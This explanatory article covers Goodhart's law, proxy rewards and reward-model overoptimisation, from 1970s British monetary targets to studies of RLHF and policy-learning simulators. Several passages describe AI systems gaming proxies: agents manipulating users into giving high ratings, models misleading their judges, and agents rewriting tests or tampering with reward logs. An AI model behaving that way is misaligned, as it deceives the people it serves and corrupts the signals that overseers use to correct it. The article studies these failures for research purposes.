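# Goodhart's law and training signals for tasks beyond human scale

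## Training signals, and tasks too large for a person to judge

A machine-learning system improves by adjusting to a training signal, which is some indication of how well it did. The signal can be a label on an example, a reward at the end of a game, or a person's judgment of an answer. For many tasks people want help with, such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system, nobody has a good signal, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that has correlated with what they want in the past. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the goal once somebody uses it as a target. The law comes up often in work on AI safety because training an AI system is an unusually thorough way of pursuing a target.

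In supervised learning, a system sees examples with the right answers attached and learns to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the system, usually called an agent, tries actions in an environment and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, instead of the right answer. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward is the agent's only source of information about what its designers wanted. Formal treatments of machine learning usually take the training signal, whether answers or rewards, as given, but, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) puts it, "in reality the training signal has to come from somewhere".

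Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where it could come from. An algorithm can supply the signal when a program can check the result: who won a game of Go, or whether a list of numbers is in order. A human can supply it by doing the task (labelling an image, steering a robot by remote control) or by judging the system's attempts. Nobody has a formula for driving "well", but most passengers know a bad drive when they sit through one. For some tasks neither source will do. The paper gives an example of each combination:

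| | Signal from an algorithm | Signal from a human | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The paper calls some of the tasks in the last column "beyond human scale". A single person cannot perform them, and cannot make enough sense of the observations to judge an agent that does. The paper's other examples are economic policy and the security of a large computer network. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues saw no existing way to train a system to do such tasks much better than a human. They proposed iterated amplification, in which people break the task into pieces small enough to judge.

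### Why the signal is missing

"Beyond human scale" lumps together several troubles, and they do not have the same cure.

A person can look at one line of a computer network's log file and decide whether it is suspicious, which is OpenAI's example of a piece of the task small enough to judge. But a large network produces far more lines than anyone can read, and an attack may be visible only in how events on several machines fit together. Additional reviewers, human or AI, would help.

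Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. One could train an AI system to predict how designs turn out in the long run, but Christiano and colleagues point out that each new data point arrives with a ten-year delay. In their toy experiments, on puzzles like finding the shortest path through a small graph, ordinary supervised learning used tens of millions of examples. An AI system that already knew a lot about cities would presumably need far fewer, but even data on a few hundred comparable transit systems, each observed for a decade, would be hard to collect.

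Judging these tasks also involves questions of value, which waiting longer or adding evaluators won't settle. To say which transit design is better, somebody has to decide how to weigh one group of riders against another, which risks are acceptable, and how much a cost today counts against a cost in thirty years. Two people could have the complete record of what a tram line did for its city and still disagree about whether the city should have built it, and therefore about which label is correct.

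Economic policy has all of these problems at once. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a human might judge an economic agent in the very long run by looking at growth over several years. That would be slow, and it would not fully solve the problem, because growth is also a proxy. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, opens with a list of everyday proxies that includes GDP for welfare, test scores for education, and step counts for health.

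Developers who cannot get the signal they want look for something they can measure now that correlates with it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. Satisfaction is easy to measure, and it is plausibly a decent guide as long as nobody optimises for it, since products that people say they like are probably, on the whole, better for them than products they hate. But an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise satisfaction is rewarded for anything that raises the ratings, including keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users into giving high marks. They cited this example, which was hypothetical and had no experiment behind it, as a case of Goodhart's law.

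### A joke about the money supply

In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to hold down inflation. They could not set it directly, so many tried to control the quantity of money, which had moved fairly regularly with national income. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in his reference entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country chose the measure of money with the steadiest record up to that date. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the central banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", and he says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

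The observation came partly from British monetary policy in the early 1970s. In May 1971 the Bank of England proposed to replace direct controls on bank lending with market mechanisms, mainly interest rates and the buying and selling of securities. Goodhart (2015), in *Competition and credit control*, calls this a decisive break. By the time the authorities in effect abandoned the scheme in December 1973, broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits) had grown by 72 per cent, according to the historian Duncan Needham (2014). Britain's highest-ever inflation and its worst banking crisis since the nineteenth century followed. The Bank's equations for how much money people would want to hold were "spectacularly wrong" in 1972, according to Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*. A 1974 Bank study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, found that the equations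 explained the behaviour of broad money since 1971 better once they included the interest rate on certificates of deposit, which probably also tracked what banks paid on large deposits. This is consistent with the new regime having changed how banks competed for money in a way the old equations did not include.

Britain's published monetary targets illustrate Goodhart's law well, but they came after his remark and so cannot have been evidence for it. Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, recounts their history from the position of a junior economist at the Bank. The Labour government announced its first target for broad money in July 1976. The Conservatives made multi-year targets the centrepiece of their economic strategy in their 1980 Budget, and that July they cut interest rates although money was still overshooting its range. The targets were revised several times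 and lasted until 1987.

Hotson's account also complicates the usual version of the British case. Officials knew from the start that they had no usable equation for broad money, and an internal note of 1977 reported that no simple one existed. Narrow money, which Britain did not target, kept reasonably stable relationships through the 1970s. The most robust equation predicted demand for banknotes, and the Bank's printing works in Essex used it. The relationship for broad money had failed by 1972, four years before the first published target, and the oil shock and a property crash soon added disturbances of their own. The survival of relationships for money that officials did not try to control is consistent with Goodhart's law, but the British case is weak evidence for a general law, and Goodhart never claimed otherwise.

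Goodhart's law spread mostly in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*). Christiano and colleagues quote this version. It is broader than Goodhart's original because it covers any measure, and blunter because it drops his qualification that regularities "tend to" collapse. Neither version gives the amount of pressure needed to cause the failure.

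### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The popular wording also does not explain why the failure happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four reasons in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, though they warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Their examples involve wind speeds and school tests, but all four reasons are easy to picture in a transit authority.

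The mildest kind is regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy equals the goal plus some random error. Selecting for a high proxy therefore also selects for errors in the proxy's favor. Suppose a city ranks a hundred route plans by forecast ridership and builds the top one. That plan is probably good, but its forecast is probably too high. If forecasting errors vary as much across the plans as true ridership does, and both follow a bell curve, a plan forecast to carry 20,000 more riders than average should be expected to carry about 10,000 more. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It must also have affected central banks' monetary measures, since the banks chose the measure with the best past record. But it can't fully explain what happened there, because this kind of selection pulls the chosen measure's performance back toward the average, and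 Goodhart saw the chosen measures do worse than the rest.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone checked it. In a city whose buses run every ten to thirty minutes, more buses per hour mean shorter waits and happier riders. An optimiser that maximises buses per hour ends up with a queue of buses at every stop, none able to move. The original relationship was real, but it fails at this extreme either because the planners fitted too simple a formula to a narrow range of data or because the street works differently once it is full. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate subtypes.

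In causal Goodhart, the authority's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Suppose punctual train lines have generally been well run. To improve punctuality, the managers add ten minutes to every journey time in the timetable. Nearly every train is now on time, but no passenger arrives sooner. The managers raised punctuality without improving how the lines are run, and this can happen even if nobody misunderstood the statistics.

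Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. The city pays a private operator for each punctual arrival, and the operator tells late drivers to skip stops. The punctuality figures don't include the passengers left at the kerb. Cases like this, where the incentive itself creates the problem, are called cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version without payment, in which others know what the regulator will select on and use that knowledge to their own advantage. They connect it with Campbell's law, an older law related to Goodhart's, which holds that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more prone it is to corruption.

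Distinguishing these four effects is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Better forecasts, for example, shrink the regressional error but do not stop an operator from skipping stops. The four often occur together, and an agent trained on satisfaction ratings might exploit noise in the ratings, drift into situations the designers never sampled, and manipulate the raters. Manheim and Garrabrant add that all these effects become more important as the proxy is optimised harder, which is why they think the problem is especially serious for AI.

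### Why people use proxies anyway

Giving up proxies is hardly an option when training a system. Without a signal the system does not learn the task, so if the true objective is unavailable, the choice is between a proxy and nothing. Public decisions are similar. A council that has to pick a transit design this year can use forecast ridership, despite its faults, or rely on the impressions of whoever is in the room, which are also open to error and manipulation.

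Neth argues against proxy optimisation but accepts that proxies let people decide when true value is too complicated to measure. He compares the resources needed to measure and pursue the true objective with the loss from maximising the proxy, which is the gap in value between the best attainable outcome and the outcome the proxy leads to. Pursuing the true objective makes sense only when the resources it takes are worth no more than that gap. If a full study of a transit plan's long-run effects would use up half of the construction budget, a crude forecast may well be the better choice. However, nobody can calculate the gap without knowing the true value of the outcomes, which was too hard to measure in the first place.

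According to Hotson, the real purpose of Britain's monetary targets was to restrain government spending, and a visible number helped with that even without a stable equation behind it. But *Setting monetary objectives*, a 1983 Bank of England article, acknowledges that the strength of an earlier, similar credit limit as an assurance still depended on a workably stable relationship between money and income.

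Neth concludes that people cannot write down a measure rich enough to capture what they value, and that maximising a measure they can write down will, under conditions he finds plausible, eventually do harm. His results are about the long run, and he accepts that optimising a proxy sometimes makes things better, though it can also make them worse from the start.

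## When more optimisation of a proxy helps and when it harms

Optimising a proxy always exploits its errors to some extent, but that need not make the outcome worse. Suppose a city is choosing among 1,000 transit plans. Each plan has a true value V, but the city sees only a forecast, which equals V plus an error e. V and e are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The city builds the plan with the highest forecast.

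The forecasts have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the winning forecast averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. As with the route plans ranked by ridership, the errors vary as much as the true values, so on average half of the winning forecast is error and the winner's true value is about 2.3. This is still far better than the average of 0 from picking at random, and it is about 70 per cent of what the city would get if it could see the true values.

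Searching harder also helps. With a million plans, the winning plan's forecast averages about 6.9 and its true value about 3.4. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for the real share of the apparent gain, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)). If the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, only a tenth of the gain is real, but a higher forecast still means a better plan on average. Regressional Goodhart with normal errors therefore can't explain overoptimisation, in which the true objective starts to fall as the proxy keeps rising.

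### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose that one plan in 1,000 also contains a data-entry mistake, which adds between 100 and 10,000 to its forecast. If the city compares 10 plans, probably none of them contains a mistake, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.1. With 100 plans it is about 1.6. With 1,000 plans there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one contains a mistake, and a plan with a mistake wins whatever its merits, so the expected true value drops to about 0.8. With 10,000 plans the winner almost certainly contains a mistake, so its expected true value is about the same as that of a plan picked at random.

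Errors like these have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the tail changes the effect of optimisation. They keep only the options that score highest on the proxy and examine how well the proxy and the goal still correlate among them. With normally distributed errors, the correlation shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the goal reaches a plateau, and further optimisation is useless but harmless. They call this a weak Goodhart's law. The strong version occurs when the errors follow a power law (the chance of an error falls only as some power of its size) with a thicker tail than the goal's. The correlation then turns negative, so among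 the top options a higher proxy score tends to go with a worse outcome.

Even a very good proxy gives little protection against thick-tailed errors. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than roughly the top half of options when the proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.9, and the top 14 per cent when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed and the correlation is 0.99, their formula puts the limit at around one option in 50 billion.

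These limits concern the correlation among the surviving options, and selection can still work when that correlation is weak. In the first transit example, the correlation between forecast and true value is 0.71 across all plans but only about 0.25 among the top thousandth, yet stricter selection keeps raising the average true value. A weak correlation at the top is a warning, but selecting for higher scores does harm only when the correlation is negative.

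Assuming that a proxy's errors are independent of the goal is optimistic. For example, a contractor with a terrible plan has more reason to falsify its forecast than one with a good plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case in which the errors average zero at every level of the goal but have their heaviest tail where the goal is lowest. Optimising the proxy then drives the goal down without limit.

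Heavy tails also matter for a common safeguard in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. The divergence is 0 if the model has not changed, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if it now gives only answers that made up a tenth of its original output, in the same proportions as before.

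*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty works well if the reward model's errors have light tails, because the optimally trained model can then reach arbitrarily high true value as developers relax the penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, some trained models get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The penalty doesn't rule these models out because KL divergence is an average, and a rare answer adds little to it. Suppose the original model gives a certain nonsense answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives that answer a reward of a million. A trained model that gives the answer once in a hundred times raises its average reward by about 10,000, at a KL divergence of less than 0.1.

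However, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found results consistent with light-tailed error. They present the catastrophe as a risk for future sources of reward, because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

### Measuring the curve

Gao and colleagues studied how the true objective changes with more optimisation of a proxy. Measuring this with human judges would have taken too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores, which they called "gold", as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

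They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, just as the city picked the plan with the highest forecast. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a distance of about 2.4. The gold score followed the curve

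R = d(a − bd),

where a is the gain per unit of distance at the start and b is the rate at which that gain shrinks. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, it looks like this:

| Distance d | Number of answers n | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

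In this example, a developer who samples 1,000 answers instead of 150 loses only about 5 per cent of the peak score. With best-of-n sampling, erasing the whole gain would take an impractically large number of samples.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(a − b log d), with different values of a and b. This curve declines more gently relative to its peak, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, compared with 2 times for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also moves the model much further for the same improvement, so a given KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

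Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted the data. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth.

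Larger reward models and more data both made the decline milder, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, and did not raise the score the model could reach at a given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance for two sizes of language model, although they had expected the larger one to overoptimise sooner.

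They explain the fall mostly by extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. They attribute the b term mainly to this kind of failure and use the a term to estimate the regressional loss.

The design's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy for people. The curves describe the gap between two reward models but leave out the gap between a person's label and what the person wants, including cases where a trained model misleads the people judging it. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

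### Stopping in time

If too much optimisation does harm, an obvious remedy is to stop early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use a geometric picture to derive a rule for when to stop.

We can describe an agent that moves between a finite number of states by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of state and action. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward rises fastest. The environment limits which points the agent can reach, and the reachable points form a solid with flat faces.

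The proxy and the true reward are two directions in this space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. Eventually it reaches a face of the solid and can raise the proxy further only by moving along that face. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, the true reward starts to fall. Each further face changes the agent's direction again, so the true reward may start to fall at any of them.

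Suppose a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the agent is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ, and the true reward can't fall while that sum stays below 90 degrees. The designer can't observe the true reward but can observe how fast the proxy is rising, which slows as φ grows. The designer therefore stops once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its unobstructed rate. For θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is half the unobstructed rate.

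Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random environments with up to 512 states. For each world, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies of varying quality. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure depends on how they made the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is deliberately pessimistic. It stops training as soon as any reward function within the angle θ might fall, even if most would still rise.

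The bigger difficulty is knowing the angle θ. In the simulations, the researchers had written both reward functions and could calculate it. A city that trains an agent to maximise ridership would need to know how far ridership could diverge from the good of its residents. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive evaluations such as expert judgment, but reliable expert judgment is lacking for tasks beyond human scale. If the designer's estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

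In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that for general-purpose AI, nobody can know in advance when more optimisation will become harmful, so developers need a principled limit on it. This is convincing for open-ended tasks, but the same ignorance makes it hard to say where the limit should be. They also argue that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, which is some evidence against this, at least for the reward models they measured.

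A designer who doesn't know the angle can instead limit how selective the optimiser is. A quantiliser picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of options by proxy score. This makes no option more than 100 times likelier than under a random pick from the whole set, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of a random pick. In the earlier example, a quantiliser with a large set of plans would pick one with a data-entry mistake about one time in ten, and the expected true value would be about 1.7. Adding more plans would not change that value, whereas taking the single best forecast out of 10,000 gave roughly zero. But if a random pick already carries a small chance of disaster, multiplying that chance by 100 may be unacceptable.

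### How much information a safe proxy needs

Early stopping and quantilisers both restrain the optimiser. The alternative is a proxy good enough to withstand a very capable optimiser. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about the true reward such a proxy would need to contain. The paper considers an agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever scores highest under an objective that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

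They compare the agent with two baselines. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random achieves little, but it also does little damage. A very capable agent with a random objective would rearrange the world into something arbitrary, which would probably be much worse. Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between the two and call performance below it catastrophic. To stay above the threshold, they prove, the proxy must contain at least

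D / p

bits of information about the true reward. D is itself a KL divergence, between the threshold and roughly what a random objective would achieve, and it is large when acceptable outcomes are rare. The other quantity, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. It matters because the designer doesn't know in advance what will be possible. Describing one good outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the proxy has to identify enough good outcomes that at least one is within reach.

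For an AI system that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound is very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose the best possible reward is 1, the threshold is 0.5, and a random objective achieves 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least 2.3 million human comparisons, a large but not impractical number. The requirement becomes impossible to meet in practice only if good outcomes are far rarer or far less attainable than this. That may be true of running an economy, but nobody has measured either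 quantity.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the others. An agent that learns that one transit plan floods a station would then learn nothing about a plan that differs only in the colour of the trains. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. They argue that the proxy can still need just as much information, but they assume that an agent that can reach one outcome in a group can reach all of them. A real city can choose a plan that produces roughly the intended kind of outcome, but it can't choose the exact number of passengers next Tuesday. Groups of outcomes are then easier to reach than single ones, so the proxy needs less information.

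Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information a designer can supply, some proxy combined with some level of restraint on the optimiser (again a KL penalty) will do better than acting without any information. But the improvement could be tiny, and the proof gives no method for finding the right level.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could produce grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the score were proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40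 per cent. Their theory also implies that the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as much data allows only a little more useful optimisation.

The evidence for slow growth looks solid, since faster-growing formulas fitted much worse, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the result with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

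### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested a proxy that had hardly any connection with the true objective from the start. In *Better Call Reward*, they trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero.

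That line stays flat despite a collapse in accuracy, because guessing at random and not answering both average zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent, and the share of responses containing a properly formatted answer fell from 90 per cent to 10.9 per cent.

The cause may simply be truncation. Sahoo and Shenk asked for the answer at the end and cut every response off at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit. The model learned to write up to the limit, and many responses probably ended before they reached the answer. The experiment can't separate this effect from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, and it consisted of a single training run. Asking for the answer first, as Sahoo and Shenk suggest, might have prevented much of the damage. The study is therefore better evidence about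 leaving a requirement out of the reward than about overoptimising a proxy that was once good.

Their score for detecting responses that merely looked lawyerly also failed, because it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already increasing. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such failures. Its classification ranges from the exploitation of surface features like length, which is the most common kind, to agents that rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs that determine their reward. The curves from the gold-model experiments give little guidance about those agents, because the models in the experiments could only write answers and had no access to the system that scored them.

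## Tax and pandemic policies learned in simulation

No government will let an agent try out millions of tax codes on its citizens, so researchers train agents on public policy by having them govern a simulated society. The agent then depends on two proxies, and a mistake in either can ruin the result. One is a formula for how well the society is doing. The other is the simulator, which has to respond to a policy roughly as real people would.

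### An economy of four workers

In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained an agent to set income taxes in a small simulated economy. Most of the researchers worked at the software company Salesforce.

The economy is a game on a grid. Four workers walk around collecting wood and stone, which they can sell to each other or use to build houses. A house earns between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each worker is a learning agent. Its reward rises with its coins, each adding less than the last, and falls with the effort of moving, gathering, trading and building. The workers start with no strategy for earning coins. After enough training they specialise, with the least skilled gathering and selling materials and the most skilled buying them and building.

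A separate agent, the planner, sets the taxes. Each game has ten tax periods, and at the start of each period the planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the period, the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see what the workers own and trade, but not how skilled they are or how hard they worked.

The workers and the planner learn at the same time, which makes training unstable. A new tax can make building houses pointless for a worker that has just learned to build lots of them, and workers may change jobs just after the planner has found a good tax. Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually raised the cap on tax rates from 10 to 100 per cent. They also rewarded the planner for continuing to vary its choices.

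The planner's objective was

social welfare = equality × productivity.

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − G × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers and G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. This equals 1 minus the ratio of the average gap between two workers' coins to twice the average holding. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. If the four workers end up with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, productivity is 100 and equality is 0.67, so social welfare, the product of the two, is about 67.

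The formula looks even-handed, but it contains a strong value judgment. With four workers who own a, b, c and d coins, from poorest to richest, a little algebra turns it into

2a + (4/3)b + (2/3)c + 0d.

The richest worker's coins add nothing to social welfare. If that worker has 400 coins instead of 40, productivity rises, but equality falls just enough to keep social welfare at 67. The richest worker's efforts raise the planner's score only through the taxes that worker pays and the materials it buys from the others. Some people would defend this view of a good society, but many would not, and it is hard to spot in the phrase "equality times productivity". The formula also leaves out effort, so the planner gets the same score whether the workers earned their coins easily or exhausted themselves.

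Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with three baselines: no taxes at all (the "free market"), the US federal schedule for a single person in 2018, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula sets the tax rate at a given income to

(1 − g) / (1 − g + αe).

Here g is the weight that the government gives to people earning more than that income, and α depends on how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises if they keep 1 per cent more of each additional coin. The best rate is lower when people react more to taxes. With g = 0.5 and α = 1, it is 36 per cent for an elasticity of 0.87 and 14 per cent for an elasticity of 3.

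Compared with the free market, the planner raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, so the product of the two was about 31 per cent higher. The planner also beat Saez's formula by 16 per cent. However, it had been trained on this product, while the version of Saez's formula used for comparison had a different objective.

A follow-up by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), *The AI Economist*, made the comparison fairer by searching for the elasticity at which Saez's formula scored best. The planner still scored more than 12 per cent higher with four workers and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. On a second objective, an average of the workers' utilities that favoured low earners, it scored about 8 per cent higher with four workers and only 2 per cent higher with ten. The researchers also tried a much simpler economy in which each of 100 workers makes a single decision.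 Saez's formula gives the optimal rates there, and the planner learned nearly the same ones. This is good evidence that the learning method works, but it does little to show whether the simulator or the objective is right.

### Workers who learn to avoid tax

The simulated workers also learned to game the tax system by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20 per cent on anything above that. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 coins in tax, but one that earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays only 70. Workers did this under both the planner's taxes and Saez's, which had lower rates on some high incomes. They did not do it under the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and alternating would increase their tax. The planner's taxes still performed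 best despite the gaming.

Nobody programmed this behaviour, and a simulation with fixed incomes would not have shown it. That matters because, as the economist Robert Lucas argued, people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a relationship estimated from data gathered under an old policy may fail under a new one. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is closely related to Goodhart's law. The Bank of England's money equations, which broke down after the reform of 1971, could illustrate either.

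In 2021, Zheng and colleagues claimed that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the workers adapt to every tax the planner tries. Their simulation partly supports this. A higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins hurt the two least skilled workers, even though they earned too little to pay it, because the most skilled worker reacted by buying less wood and stone, and prices fell. Saez's formula assumes that people's reactions don't affect each other in this way. A conventional estimate from the simulated data put the elasticity at around 0.87, but the formula performed best with a value of around 3. The researchers attribute much of the mismatch to these knock-on effects.

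Still, the claim is too strong. The workers adapt only by choosing from a fixed list of actions in pursuit of a fixed goal, and the researchers wrote both. A simulated worker can't emigrate, retire early, take payment in cash or vote the planner out. If real people value leisure more than the simulated workers do, the simulation will mispredict their response to a tax, however long the workers train. With adaptive agents, the researchers no longer have to assume that behaviour stays constant, but they must now assume that they have described people's options and preferences correctly, and they can't check that by running more simulations.

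In 2020, Zheng and colleagues had groups of four Americans play a version of the game online, for real money, under each of the four tax systems. They removed trading because no interface they tried was usable enough, and cut the income brackets to a third of their original values because people produced less than the simulated workers. Measured by equality times productivity, the learned tax beat the free market but had no clear lead over Saez's formula or the US schedule. The trial did not test the 16 per cent lead, because it used a fixed set of rates that had only roughly matched Saez's formula in simulation. In a second batch of games, the learned tax did significantly better than all three baselines on a measure that gives more weight to the poorest players.

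Neither result deserves much weight. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 games because the players in each together earned fewer than 1,000 coins. They meant to exclude cases such as lost connections, but productivity was half of what they were measuring. Human players also blocked each other's access to wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. In the follow-up, Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for use as real policy.

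### A pandemic agent that ignores politics

The planner trained on the same objective its designers used to judge it, so those experiments can't show what happens when the objective is wrong. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote flawed rewards and observed how more capable agents behaved under them.

One of the simulators Pan and colleagues used models the spread of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent receives test results and decides whether to tighten, loosen or keep the five-stage social-distancing rules. The true reward combines public health, the economy and political cost. The researchers made two flawed versions of this reward, one that gave too little weight to health and one that left out political cost.

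Leaving political cost out of the proxy reward made the true reward fall as the agents' neural networks grew, whereas underweighting health did not. Smaller agents still earned a reasonable true reward, but beyond a certain size it dropped sharply. The larger agents had learned to impose strict rules early, before many people were in hospital. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high. But the public had to live under strict rules with little visible sign of an epidemic, which the true reward counted as a heavy political cost.

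Giving a goal too little weight can be dangerous, just as omitting it can. In the same study's traffic simulator, too small a penalty for changing lanes caused a similar collapse. Across all four simulators, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those cases the fall was sudden, and a developer who tested only small agents would have had no warning.

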